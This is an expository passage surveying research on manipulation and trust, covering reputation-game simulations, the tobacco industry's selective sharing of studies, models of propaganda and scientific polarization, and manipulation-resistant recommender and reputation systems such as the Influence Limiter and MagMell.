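The receivers in these models remember everything and know which kinds of sender they might be facing. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, instead simulated agents that have small memories and have to work out who is honest as they go. In the basic version, three agents talk in pairs, only about how honest one of the three is. Each agent tells the truth with its own fixed frequency and tries to get the others to estimate that frequency as high as possible.

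An agent stores its opinion of another agent roughly as a count of honest statements and a count of lies. When it lies, it slightly shifts what it thinks the listener already believes, upwards if the lie is about itself or an agent who speaks well of it, and downwards if the lie is about an agent who speaks badly of it. One lie in ten comes with a visible "blush".

A listener judges each message by something like the odds formula. If it thinks the speaker is honest 80 percent of the time, it starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the message is honest. A blush proves that the speaker is lying, while a speaker that describes itself as worse than the listener had thought is believed, because the listener treats this as a confession. Critical listeners also consider a surprising message more likely to be a lie, and the most sophisticated ones ask whether the message looks more like the speaker's real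 opinion or like a lie tailored to them. The listener then weighs the possibilities that the message is honest and that it is a lie, and stores the result as simple counts. These counts can't record how beliefs about different agents are connected, so the listener loses, for example, the knowledge that one of two agents who accuse each other must be lying.

The surprise test has a weakness, because agents judge what counts as surprising by the median of their last ten surprises. In one run, a propagandist kept proclaiming its own near-perfect honesty to isolated critical listeners. The two who had doubts became more sceptical at first, but after five rounds the repeated surprises had raised their medians, and the propagandist's reputation with them began to rise. The effect was strongest on the listener who had started out most sceptical, and it wore off once the claim was no longer new.

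Enßlin and colleagues then gave the least honest agent different strategies and ran each a hundred times.

| Strategy | What the agent does | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | mixes lies with honest statements | about 0.2 on average |
| Deceptive | lies every time | about 0.4 on average |
| Clever | lies every time and judges messages in the most sophisticated way | about the same as deceptive |
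| Manipulative | adds flattery to the clever strategy and seeks out the least trusted agents | the highest average, and above 0.95 nearly five times as often as clever |

Lying all the time worked better than lying often, mainly because a constant liar never confesses. Flattery helped because dishonest agents who were flattered lied in the flatterer's favour in return. An agent that told the truth 97 percent of the time had an average reputation of only about 0.65, even against an ordinary liar, because its honest statements looked like lies to agents who believed something else. Enßlin and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies are ad hoc, and no agent in the game can check a claim against outside facts, so the ranking may not carry over to other settings.

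The agents in these runs knew from the start how often liars blush, but in *Learned Insignificance of Credibility Signs* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2025) agents had to learn it. An agent that firmly trusts a liar and sees it blush may conclude that blushing doesn't mean much. Agents learned what a blush meant when there was some lying around them, but those near a completely deceptive agent could unlearn it and then hold on to false beliefs despite good evidence. They could recover among new agents, even if those agents weren't entirely honest.

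*Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (Kainz, Sulik and colleagues, 2026) scales the game up to 50 agents. One of them never tells the truth and campaigns for its own reputation, praising itself to groups of well-regarded agents and flattering dishonest ones in private. The other 49 at first prefer to talk about agents they have already heard a lot about. In networks of loosely linked small groups, which resemble human social networks, the campaigner often reached a reputation above 0.95. An agent that lied just as consistently but didn't campaign typically reached about 0.4.

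When the other agents picked their topics at random, the campaigner's reputation fell to about 0.1 in these networks and to about 0.2 in sparse, ring-like ones. The campaigner remained just as central to the network, but the others now talked mostly about one another and so learned whom to trust. In the small-group networks, random choice helped even when only a quarter of them used it. Those agents benefited most, but the rest also became harder to fool.

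Kainz and colleagues tested this against a single manipulator, and several working together might be harder to resist. Spreading attention widely can also leave a liar undetected. When the agents chose topics at random and nobody campaigned, the agent that always lied usually kept a reputation near 0.5, the value everyone starts with, because most of the others never heard anything about it.

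## The tobacco industry's selective use of real studies

The campaigner in those simulations never tells the truth, but a propagandist can also mislead people by showing them only selected results from honest research. American tobacco companies did this in the 1950s, when researchers were linking smoking to lung cancer.

In December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed on a campaign designed by the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In a memo quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*, the firm regretted that there was no way to "stop people from being interested in their health". In January 1954, the companies announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 448 newspapers and promised independent research. In April, the committee published a booklet of excerpts from scientific articles that cast doubt on the link with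 cancer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2003), which set out this history when it sued the companies, the booklet went to 176,800 doctors and to a press list of 15,000 that included members of Congress.

The companies saw a much fuller sample of the research. *The state of knowledge regarding tobacco harm, 1920-1964* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2006) found that the committee ran an unbiased and fairly comprehensive literature review for its members, and from 1956 sent them summaries of new studies within about ten weeks of publication. Its public statements, however, differed significantly from those of the health authorities, who were reading similar evidence. Kessler, the judge in the lawsuit, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the companies jointly denied the link in public while recognising it in internal documents.

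The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway called this the Tobacco Strategy in their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The strategy's effect is hard to judge from the history, because smoking was part of everyday life and the companies gave money to politicians, so regulation might have been slow anyway. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner therefore built a model in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) to test whether choosing which studies people see could mislead them on its own.

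### Scientists, policy makers and a propagandist

Scientists know that an old treatment, A, works half the time. A new treatment, B, works with probability 0.5 + ε, but the scientists know only that it is either better than A by ε or worse by ε. Each scientist starts with a random probability that B is better. In every round, those who put that probability above 0.5 try B on n patients and share the number of successes with their contacts. The others use A, which provides no new information.

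Everyone who hears a result updates by Bayes' rule. If x of the n patients recover, the result multiplies the odds that B is better by

$$\left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{2x-n}$$

When B works 55 percent of the time, each success multiplies the odds by 11/9 and each failure divides them by 11/9, so the exponent on 11/9 is the number of successes minus the number of failures.

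Policy makers do no research. They start out sceptical, each assigning a probability between 0 and 0.5 to B being better, and they listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and wants policy makers to prefer A. It never talks to the scientists, so it can't affect what they conclude.

Weatherall and colleagues simulated communities of 4 to 50 scientists, studies of 1 to 1,000 trials, and success rates for B from 0.51 to 0.7. Each scientist shared results either with two neighbours in a ring or with all the others. They ran each combination 1,000 times, ending each run when the scientists agreed. The averages cover only the runs in which the scientists reached the truth, which were at least 90 percent of the total.

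### Passing on the results that mislead

In the strategy that Weatherall and colleagues call *selective sharing*, the propagandist forwards every result in which B failed more often than it worked, and no others. These results are all genuine. (The real booklet fit this strategy less closely, since the Department of Justice says many of its contributors had close ties to the industry.) Under many conditions, the scientists all still became convinced that B is better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that it is worse.

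The odds formula shows when this happens. If B works 55 percent of the time, a ten-trial study has on average one more success than failures, so each scientist a policy maker listens to adds an average of one net success per round. About 26 percent of such studies have fewer than five successes, and these have on average three more failures than successes. Each scientist in the community therefore gives the propagandist an average of about 0.79 net failures per round, whether or not the policy maker listens to that scientist. If 20 scientists test B, the propagandist gets almost 16 net failures per round, so a policy maker tends to drift toward the false belief after listening to 15 of the scientists, but slowly toward the truth after listening to 16.

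A larger scientific community can therefore make the policy maker worse off. In a community of ten, a policy maker who hears from eight scientists gets barely enough evidence to outweigh the propaganda. If the community grows to 50 and the policy maker still hears from only eight, the propagandist can report nearly 40 net failures per round against the scientists' eight net successes. A bigger difference between the treatments helps because fewer studies point the wrong way. At a success rate of 0.7, under 5 percent of ten-trial studies are misleading in this way.

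In earlier models of this kind, scientists who shared results with fewer colleagues took longer to agree but were more often right, because a run of bad luck was less likely to mislead them all. A long debate helps policy makers only if the scientists influence them more than the propagandist does. With a success rate of 0.7 and 20 trials per study, policy makers did better when the scientists were arranged in a ring and agreed slowly. With a success rate of 0.55 and five trials, they did better when the scientists agreed quickly, because the propagandist had less time. The American debate over smoking was long, and Kessler dates the scientific consensus to the Surgeon General's report of 1964.

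### Funding studies and publishing only some

The other strategy, *biased production*, is to pay for new research and publish only the results that favour A. In the model, the propagandist tests B exactly as an honest scientist would and does not fabricate any data.

A propagandist with a larger budget misleads policy makers more, but how it divides the budget matters just as much. Suppose it can afford 1,000 trials of a treatment that works 55 percent of the time. If it published every result, the published data would contain about 100 more successes than failures.

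| Trials per study | Number of studies | Share of studies that fall below half | Net failures it can expect to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 79 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | under 0.1% | under 0.01 |

In a large study, lucky and unlucky patients mostly cancel out. If the same patients are split among many small studies, some studies will contain mostly unlucky ones, and a propagandist can publish only those. At the extreme, a propagandist who treats each patient as a separate study can publish 450 failures and no successes.

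In one set of simulations, ten scientists ran ten trials each, policy makers heard all the results, and the propagandist could run 50 trials per round. The scientists supplied ten net successes per round. Fifty one-trial studies would give the propagandist 22 or 23 failures to publish, enough to outweigh the scientists' successes, while five ten-trial studies would yield only about four net failures and a single fifty-trial study about one. In the simulations, the smaller the propagandist's studies were, the worse the policy makers' beliefs became. In practice, the propagandist is presumably limited by how small a study a journal or newspaper will take seriously.

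Small studies by independent scientists help a selective sharer in the same way. When Weatherall and colleagues gave a community 100 trials per round and divided them among more and more scientists, policy makers did well without a propagandist however the trials were divided, but did worse with one as the studies shrank. Treatments that are barely better than the alternative are an exception. At a success rate of about 0.501, larger studies are more likely to point the wrong way over the whole range they examined, partly because exact ties become rarer.

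Selective sharing can work better than biased production when many scientists are running small studies, because they produce plenty of misleading results that the industry doesn't have to pay for. It is also safer for the industry, since readers may dismiss research that it paid for. Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies rather than many small ones, or that scientists combine their small studies before publishing. Universities currently reward scientists for publishing often, which gives them good reason to run many small studies and publish them separately.

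### A receiver who allows for the selection

Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy makers as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. This seems too generous, because the policy makers are naive receivers who ignore how the propagandist chose which evidence to send.

Suppose 20 scientists have each run a ten-trial study, and the propagandist forwards five results, three with four successes each and two with three successes each. The success rate is either 0.55 or 0.45, and a receiver who hears from nobody else starts by giving each a probability of 0.5.

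| What the receiver assumes about the five results | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|
| They are an ordinary sample | 0.06 |
| The propagandist would have found five bad results whatever the truth | 0.62 |
| They are all the bad results there were, out of 20 studies | 0.96 |

The last receiver reasons that the other 15 studies must each have had at least five successes. The chance of that is 74 percent for a study of the better treatment and 50 percent for a study of the worse one, so each missing study multiplies the odds that B is better by about 1.5. The propagandist has, in effect, told this receiver that three quarters of the research was not bad for B. The middle receiver doesn't know how many studies there were and can learn only from how bad the forwarded results are. Those results are slightly less bad than the worst results of an inferior treatment would tend to be.

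So a reader who allows for selection removes the propagandist's advantage here, but to learn the truth from the selected studies, the reader must also know how many studies exist. A public register of trials provides that number. Real readers probably fall between these rows. The receivers in Cai and Wang's experiments discounted biased senders, but too little.

The policy makers in the model also mistakenly count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. That may be true of people, but double counting isn't rational. When the researchers removed it, the results were similar but the propagandist was weaker, especially against policy makers who heard many scientists. In the example with 20 scientists, the number a policy maker needs to hear falls from 16 to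 nine. With five-trial studies, the propagandist would beat even a policy maker who heard every scientist, but only if the policy maker counted the repeats.

Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers might adjust their updating to allow for filtered evidence, an idea they credit to a comment by David Manheim and leave for later work. Their model is best read as showing how selective evidence affects an audience that doesn't account for the selection.

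### Journalists who report both sides

Journalists can also select evidence without meaning to mislead anyone. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to give controversial subjects balanced coverage, which in practice meant giving the sides roughly equal time. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to get its preferred science on air.

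Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who is the policy makers' only source. Each round, the journalist reports one randomly chosen result that favours B and one that favours A, repeating an old result if a side has nothing new. They compared this journalist with one who reports two results at random and one who reports everything. Balanced reporting never improved policy makers' beliefs and often made them much less accurate.

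Reporting one result from each side slowed policy makers' learning but didn't reverse it. In ten-trial studies with a success rate of 0.55, the average result favouring B has about 3.5 net successes, and the average result favouring A has about 3 net failures. A balanced pair therefore contributes only about half a net success, compared with two for a random pair, so policy makers learn about a quarter as fast. A policy maker who knew that the journalist always reported one result from each side could at least partly correct for this, but could no longer learn from how many results each side had.

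### Bias without any bad science

Companies can also shift the research itself. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) describes how the tobacco campaign depended on creating conflicts of interest between industry and academic scientists. But *Experimentation by industrial selection* (Holman and Bruner) argues that industry money can bias a scientific community without corrupting any individual. This requires only that scientists use different methods and that successful scientists get ahead. A company finds scientists whose existing methods tend to produce results it likes, and funds them. With this money, they publish more, run bigger studies and train more students, who use the same methods.

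Weatherall and colleagues retell an example about a class of heart drugs. Some researchers judged the drugs by whether they reduced irregular heartbeats and found them highly successful. Others later counted deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. The pharmaceutical industry had funded only the research on heartbeats.

The remedies for selective sharing don't work well here. Larger studies would only have measured the effect on heartbeats more precisely. Hearing from every scientist also helps less, because the funding has changed what scientists as a group study. A receiver would have to ask why so many researchers were measuring one thing and so few the other.

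Much of what the tobacco committee paid for looks more like industrial selection than biased production. Companies contributed about $473 million to the general fund of the committee and its successor between 1954 and 1999. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, most of the committee's research money went to other possible causes of cancer, such as genetics and the environment, and very little to direct tests of smoking. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His results were important, and they also let the industry point to a cause of lung cancer other than smoking. The Department of Justice also accuses the companies of hiding unfavourable findings.

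### When scientists distrust one another

An obvious defence is to distrust suspicious sources. In an earlier model by Holman and Bruner, a biased agent tests only the worse treatment and gets inflated success rates for it. Scientists can give less weight to a source whose results look improbable to them, and the community does much better when they do. Some scientists are still misled because the biased results have already changed their beliefs, so those results no longer look improbable. Larger studies make the biased agent easier to spot.

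A different rule is to distrust people who disagree with you. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) tests this rule in a community with no propagandist, where everyone shares honest results with everyone else. Its motivating case is the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides seem to want the same thing for their patients, but each side discounts the other's evidence.

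Let d be the difference between two scientists' probabilities that B is better, and let m measure how quickly disagreement destroys trust. O'Connor and Weatherall use a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence, and their formula simplifies to

$$\text{new belief}=\text{old belief}+\max(0,\,1-md)\times(\text{belief with full trust}-\text{old belief})$$

The trust weight is 1 − md, and it reaches zero when the two scientists' beliefs are 1/m apart. In one of their examples, a scientist whose belief is at 0.6 tests B, which has a true success rate of 60 percent, gets seven successes in ten, and moves to 0.88. A colleague at 0.3 would move to 0.68 with full trust but, with m = 2, has a trust weight of 0.4 and moves only to 0.45. Both have moved toward the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so the colleague will trust the first scientist's next result even less.

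They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with 2 to 20 scientists. Without distrust, the community always reached agreement, usually on the truth. With distrust, half the runs ended in lasting polarization, in which some scientists were almost certain that B is better, while others rejected this and had stopped listening to them. 40 percent ended in agreement on the truth and 10 percent in agreement on the wrong answer. These shares depend on the settings they chose, but stronger distrust consistently produced more polarization and more false beliefs. Even at m = 1, where lasting polarization can't occur, agreement took two to three times as long as it did without distrust.

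In another version, scientists suspect that people whose views are far from their own are trying to mislead them, so they move the opposite way. Polarization becomes slightly more common, and the doubters become nearly certain that B is worse. The follow-up *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) lets trust depend on agreement about several subjects. People then form factions that share beliefs on unrelated topics, so disagreement about one question can stop them from learning about another.

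A propagandist could presumably exploit this by pushing policy makers' beliefs far enough from the scientists' that they stop listening to the scientists, and then stop campaigning. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that people should instead distrust sources whose results persistently differ from those of most other sources. A selective sharer would often fail that test. If B works 55 percent of the time, there is about a one in 800 chance that five randomly picked ten-trial studies would all show it working less than half the time. The propagandist could hide better by adding a few favourable studies, but this would weaken its message.

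For communities that have already split, they propose that a neutral group review the evidence, since its views would be closer to each side's than the sides are to each other. With m = 1.5, a sceptic with a credence of 0.2 ignores anyone above 0.87 but gives a reviewer at 0.5 a trust weight of 0.55. But honest reviewers will change their minds as they read, and if they approach certainty faster than the sceptic follows, the sceptic will stop listening to them too.

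## Fake raters in recommendation systems

O'Connor and Weatherall advise distrusting sources that keep disagreeing with most of the others. This advice depends on the sources being different people, but on a website where accounts are free, one person can create most of the accounts. Researchers call these extra accounts *fake identities*, or Sybils. They are a particular problem for recommendation systems, which use some people's ratings to predict what other people will like.

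Van Roy and Yan describe how a vendor could open many accounts and use each one to praise its own product and pan its competitors'. They also recount an incident, reported in 2002, in which someone manipulated Amazon's recommendations to show a sex manual for gay men to people who looked at a well-known evangelist's spiritual guide. On the news site Digg, a side market grew up where people could pay for high ratings on their articles.

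Many researchers have tried to recognise fake accounts by their rating patterns, but an attacker who learns what the detector looks for can presumably avoid it. Throwing out the most extreme ratings doesn't help if fake accounts outnumber honest ones, which can easily happen because few honest users rate any given item. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami summarise the Influence Limiter, a method they introduced in 2007. It restricts how much harm any account can do before it has done some good, without trying to work out which accounts are fake.

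### A budget for each rater

The algorithm makes predictions for one user, the target, and treats every other account as a possible source of information about what the target will like. The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts the system must withstand, and c, the most total damage those accounts may do.

1. Each account starts with a budget of c/n.
2. When an account rates an item, the system works out how much that rating could worsen the prediction. It then shrinks the rating's influence until the budget covers the possible harm.
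3. When the target eventually rates the item, the system compares the prediction's error just before the account's rating with its error just after. It adds any improvement to the account's budget and subtracts any harm.

Resnick and Sami borrowed the measure in step 3 from prediction markets, where a trader's profit depends on the price at the time of the trade. An account that only repeats what the system already predicts earns nothing.

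Suppose c = 1 and n = 100, so every account starts with a budget of 0.01. The system predicts the probability that the target will like an item, and squared error measures the damage. Each prediction starts at 0.5, and a favourable rating with full influence would raise it to 0.9. The system can satisfy step 2 by letting the rating move the prediction by a fraction of that distance equal to the account's budget, up to the whole distance. Moving the whole way adds at most 1 to the squared error, and moving 1 percent of the way adds at most 0.01.

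An honest rater's first favourable rating therefore moves the prediction only from 0.5 to 0.504. If the target likes the item, the squared error falls by about 0.004 and the rater's budget rises to 0.014. An attacker who praises an item the target dislikes moves the prediction just as far, but its budget falls to 0.006. In the table, the honest rater makes one mistake, on the third item, and the attacker misleads every time.

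| After item | Honest rater | Honest rater's budget | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | right | 0.0140 | 0.0060 |
| 2 | right | 0.0195 | 0.0036 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.0117 | 0.0021 |
| 4 | right | 0.0163 | 0.0013 |

Each correct rating multiplies a rater's small budget by about 1.4, and each wrong one multiplies it by about 0.6. A rater who is right 15 times in a row reaches full influence. The attacker's influence shrinks toward zero.

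### Why the damage can't exceed c

An account can never use more than its budget, so the harm it does can't exceed the good it has done by more than c/n. A hundred fake accounts can therefore do net damage of at most 100 × 0.01 = 1. This limit holds even if they all rate the same item, because the system measures each rating's effect relative to the prediction after the previous rating, and these effects add up to the total change.

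If all 100 accounts praise one bad item, each moves the prediction 1 percent of the remaining distance to 0.9. Together they raise it from 0.5 to about 0.75, which adds 0.32 to the squared error, about a third of the total damage they can ever do. Without the limiter, a single fake account could add 0.56 on every item it rated, with no limit on the total. The proof doesn't depend on the number or share of honest raters.

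A more patient attacker could rate honestly for a while to build up its budget and then use it on dishonest ratings. The bound still holds, because the attacker must first improve the predictions by as much as it later worsens them. Resnick and Sami point out that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

Limiting net damage doesn't protect any particular item. A vendor could rate 15 films accurately when it has no interest in them, then use its full influence to raise its own film from 0.5 to 0.9. The target's predictions have still improved overall, and the vendor has got the recommendation it wanted. Resnick and Sami chose a net limit because a fixed limit on each item would never let good raters gain influence. They argue that attackers won't bother if the damage is limited. That seems right about attackers who want to wreck the system, but less so about a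 vendor promoting a single film.

### What honest raters lose

A system could resist manipulation perfectly by ignoring every rating. The Influence Limiter ignores much less than that, but it does waste most of what a new honest rater knows. Resnick and Sami measure the waste as the extra prediction error that the limits cause, added up over everything the rater ever rates, and prove that for each honest rater it is at most of order

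$$\log\frac{n}{c}$$

The logarithm appears because budgets grow by multiplication. In the example, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 cuts the starting budget to 0.0001, so a rater who is always right needs 29 ratings to reach full influence instead of 15.

*The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proves that no algorithm with the same guarantee can avoid this loss. In the worst case, any such algorithm must discard information of order log(n/c) from every genuine rater.

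The proof uses attackers who rate at random. A random guesser has an even chance of rating each item correctly, so about one in 128 will be right seven times in a row. If there are 100 fake accounts, a perfect record over seven items is fairly good evidence that a rater knows something. If there are a million, nearly 8,000 of them will have the same record by luck, and the system would need about 20 items to rule out nearly all of them. Until then, it has to limit the influence of everyone with a good record, including honest raters.

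If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, no rater's track record is long enough to prove they can be trusted. Any system that resists such an attacker must ignore everything honest raters tell it, so it can't be useful.

The guarantee is also limited because the system holds a rater responsible only for the immediate change in the prediction, although a rating can affect how the system interprets later ones. For example, an attacker might rate two films alike so that the system treats them as similar. When honest users later praise the first film, the system would wrongly recommend the second and hold those users responsible for the error. Resnick and Sami consider this kind of attack a more serious threat in recommendation systems than in markets, because the algorithms that combine ratings are well known and predictable.

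The algorithm also needs the target to rate the item eventually. If a false rating puts the target off a good film, the target may never watch it, and the attacker is then not penalized. Resnick and Sami leave correcting for this kind of selection to later work, and they leave open how to combine evidence from several targets safely. In the basic algorithm, a rater who has proved reliable for one target starts again with c/n for the next.

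### Protecting every honest group at once

The Influence Limiter needs the same raters to advise the same target many times, but in a large online community, two people may deal with each other only once. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a protocol for this harder case.

The model has N users and T rounds. In each round, two users, chosen at random or by some outside system, can agree to interact. If both agree, each gets a payoff between −ρ and ρ and learns only their own. If either declines, both get 0. The model describes a recommendation system when one of the two "users" is an item, such as a restaurant or a film, that always agrees and has no payoff.

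For any group H whose members follow the protocol, Christiano compares what they earn with OPT(H), which is what they would have earned by interacting only with one another. The difference is the group's *regret*. The protocol limits regret for every such group at once, and it needs no information about who belongs to which. One group might be horror fans together with the horror films they enjoy, and another might be people who hate horror together with a different set of films. The limit holds even if attackers form a large majority and coordinate with one another.

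His motivating example is a community whose members can do each other favours. Alice loses 1 by doing Bob a favour, and Bob gains slightly more than 1 on average, but each favour gives him either 0 or some large amount. If Bob reports that he got nothing, other users can't tell whether he was unlucky, Alice didn't do the favour, or Bob is lying.

### Adjusting who interacts with whom

The protocol keeps a table P with an entry for each pair of users, giving the probability that they should interact if the chance arises. Every entry starts at 1, so at first everybody trusts everybody. After each round, the users broadcast their payoffs, and a learning algorithm proposes two sets of adjustments. "Join" adjustments J raise the probability for some pairs and "cut" adjustments C lower it for others:

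$$P_{\text{new}}=P-C\,P+J\,(1-P)$$

Suppose that two members of an honest group currently interact with probability 0.5, and that each of them also interacts with outsiders with probability 0.5. The best adjustment for that group would set J to 1/4 for pairs inside it and C to 1/4 for pairs that cross its boundary. The first probability would rise to 0.625 and the second would fall to 0.375. (The full algorithm also adds a small constant to J, so it never quite stops testing any pair.)

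To see why this protects every group, let W be what group H is earning under the current table. The adjustment just described keeps three quarters of each old probability and adds a quarter of the ideal one, so the group would earn ¾W + ¼OPT(H). The improvement is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\bigl(\mathrm{OPT}(H)-W\bigr)$$

Therefore, whenever a group is doing much worse than it could, some simple adjustment would help it a lot. Over time, the learning algorithm's adjustments are guaranteed to do nearly as well as any fixed adjustment of this kind would have done. No group can have a large shortfall for long, because the algorithm would then have missed a large improvement, which contradicts the guarantee.

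Christiano calls it counterintuitive that the algorithm adjusts the table instead of filling it in directly. The adjustments can accumulate into complicated patterns with many overlapping groups, and the more direct approaches he tried couldn't protect all groups at once. The adjustments also have to be small, because if the table changed a lot between rounds, a change that would have improved it in one round might not improve it in the next.

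Favours need another mechanism because they help one person and hurt the other. Every user has a balance in an internal currency, which rises when they give and falls when they receive. The planner scores each interaction by averaging the two payoffs, weighted by the users' balances. Suppose a favour lowers Alice's payoff by 1 and raises Bob's by 1.2. If both have a balance of 1, the score is (−1 + 1.2)/2 = 0.1, so the planner encourages the pair to interact. If Bob has received so many favours that his balance is 0.1, while Alice's is still 1, the score is (−1 + 0.12)/1.1 = −0.8, and the planner starts to separate them.

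Christiano tried simpler currencies, but they failed because manipulators could hoard money until honest users had too little left to interact with one another. In this system, a low balance never blocks an interaction outright, because each unit of currency becomes more valuable to a user as their balance runs out.

### How much the protocol loses

Christiano proves that every group's expected payoff is at least

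$$\mathrm{OPT}(H)-O\!\left(\rho\,(NT^2)^{1/3}\right)$$

If every user has k rounds, so that T = kN, the regret is of order ρNk^{2/3}. Each additional user, honest or not, adds about ρk^{2/3}. A user could gain or lose at most about ρk over k interactions, so the regret per user shrinks relative to that maximum as k grows. Ignoring constant factors, it is 10 percent of the maximum after 1,000 interactions and 1 percent after a million.

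The loss per honest user depends only on the proportion of users who are honest, not on the size of the community. If just one in ten is honest, each honest user bears ten times the loss they would if everyone were honest. Similarly, a small group with very specific tastes can gain more from good recommendations but has fewer people to share the loss. The guarantee covers groups of every size, so nobody has to choose the right size in advance.

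Christiano also proves that no protocol can reduce the regret below order ρ(NT)^{1/2} in the worst case, or about ρk^{1/2} for each user. In the proof, every payoff is a coin toss, so each user's expected payoff is zero. Some groups will still do well together by luck, and a guarantee for every group has to cover them too. A cheat can exploit the same randomness. Over k interactions, an honest user's total payoff can easily vary by about ρk^{1/2} through luck, so a cheat who takes no more than that looks like an honest user with bad luck. At 1,000 interactions, this lower bound is about 3 percent of the maximum, compared with 10 percent for the protocol. Christiano thinks a better algorithm could probably close the gap.

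He acknowledges many limits. With plausible numbers, the guarantee for favours becomes meaningful only after tens of thousands of interactions per user, although he thinks tighter bounds could reduce this to hundreds. The protocol only accepts or rejects proposed interactions, so it can help a user decide whether to trust a merchant, but not which of several hundred is best. It also handles one interaction at a time and needs heavy central computation.

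Christiano's guarantee also assumes that users are honest. A user who understates what they got from a favour pays less for it, so users who follow the protocol give up an advantage. If someone lies a lot, soon nobody will want to deal with them, but lying a little can still benefit them. Christiano adapts a known impossibility result about bargaining between a buyer and a seller to show that no protocol with his full guarantee can remove this temptation in general.

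Fake identities remain a serious weakness of the protocol. It limits the damage from each dishonest account but not the total, so an attacker with ten times as many accounts may do ten times as much harm. Dishonest accounts can also invent interactions among themselves, which increases T and weakens the guarantee for everyone else. One suggestion is that new users pay a deposit of at least ρ before each interaction with an established user and get it back if the interaction goes well, so that attackers could recover their money only by being useful.

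### Making identities expensive and combining signals

Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, takes up the idea that accounts should cost something. Prost proposes MagMell, a network where researchers publish without prior review and a reputation system determines which work gets attention. The paper cites Douceur's earlier result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent fake ones under realistic conditions. It also cites Cheng and Friedman's proof that a reputation rule that treats all accounts alike can't resist fake identities, though some rules that start from trusted accounts can.

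In MagMell, a newcomer can get a reputation by having an existing member vouch for them. The member locks up some of their own reputation for about a year and loses it if the newcomer turns out to be fake. Each member can vouch for about five people a year. Trust then spreads from several randomly drawn sets of members, so a cluster of fake accounts with few links to real researchers gets little of it.

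The system also computes several signals for each author, such as how much recognition their papers get, how trusted the people citing them are, and how often they and their citers cite each other. It ranks authors by their lowest signal. Prost compares this to treating an infection with several drugs, where a microbe that mutates to resist one drug is still exposed to the others. An author who buys citations from fake accounts gains recognition but lowers how trusted their typical citer is.

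Prost proves that, in a simplified linear model, the gain from cheating is unlimited if some mix of tricks raises every signal by more than the mix costs. Otherwise, the gain is at most the gap between the author's strongest and weakest honest signals. Prost doesn't claim that the gain is always limited in MagMell.

The tests used simulated researchers. In one test, a newcomer with one strong paper added citations from fake accounts. The table shows the change in the newcomer's rank in percentage points, before subtracting the cost of the attack.

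| Fake citations | Rank by lowest signal | Rank by average signal | Rank by recognition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −60 | +15 | +16 |
| 100 | −62 | +34 | +33 |
| 400 | −62 | +42 | +39 |

Averaging lets the gain in recognition offset the drop in trust, but the lowest-signal rule doesn't. Citation rings and large numbers of computer-generated papers also lost rank under the lowest-signal rule, although adding five generated papers still gained the newcomer about three points.

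These results also suggest that someone with 20 fake accounts could get a rival penalized by using them to cite the rival's work, since citing an author doesn't require permission. Prost's figures don't measure this harm. The main protection would be the human review that MagMell requires when a warning signal takes ten or more points from an author.

Like the Influence Limiter, the method harms honest users. The correlation between honest researchers' rank and their real quality was 0.51 using the lowest signal and 0.62 using the average. About 5 percent of honest accounts were sent for human review, and those with unusual but legitimate habits were sent nearly three times as often as the rest. 23 percent of honest researchers would have ranked higher by abandoning their account and starting a new one, so the method depends heavily on how hard new accounts are to get.

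A warning system that flags the most unusual 2 percent of accounts also fails against a group that makes up 5 percent of accounts, because most of the group's members no longer look unusual. Such a group ranked 34 points above honest researchers of the same quality. When Prost added a fixed limit on how often authors could return citations, the group ranked 27 points below the honest researchers.

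MagMell also lets readers stake reputation on their judgement of a paper, which they gain or lose depending on how much independent recognition the paper later gets. At first, people who endorsed papers at random gained a little reputation, because an endorsement brought a paper more readers and therefore more recognition. Measuring recognition relative to the number of readers fixed this.

Criticism was harder to reward than endorsement. About 98 percent of honest criticisms were never settled, because a criticised paper had on average only 1.4 independent readers when the system tried to settle the stake, compared with 79 for an endorsed one. Few people read these papers mainly because the system already ranked them low. Removing the criticism's effect on a paper's visibility made almost no difference. Reserving 15 percent of all reading for criticised papers cut the unsettled share to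 81 percent, but lowered the correlation between rank and quality in that simulation from 0.85 to 0.73. Prost suggests asking randomly chosen panels to read a criticised paper when enough reputation is at stake, but hasn't tested this.

All the attackers in these tests followed fixed plans. Taking the geometric mean of the signals also made every tested attack lose rank, and it was more accurate for honest researchers than taking the lowest signal. Prost has designed a further simulation in which attackers evolve in response to the rules, which may change how the defences compare.

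## Prediction markets and payment for accurate reports

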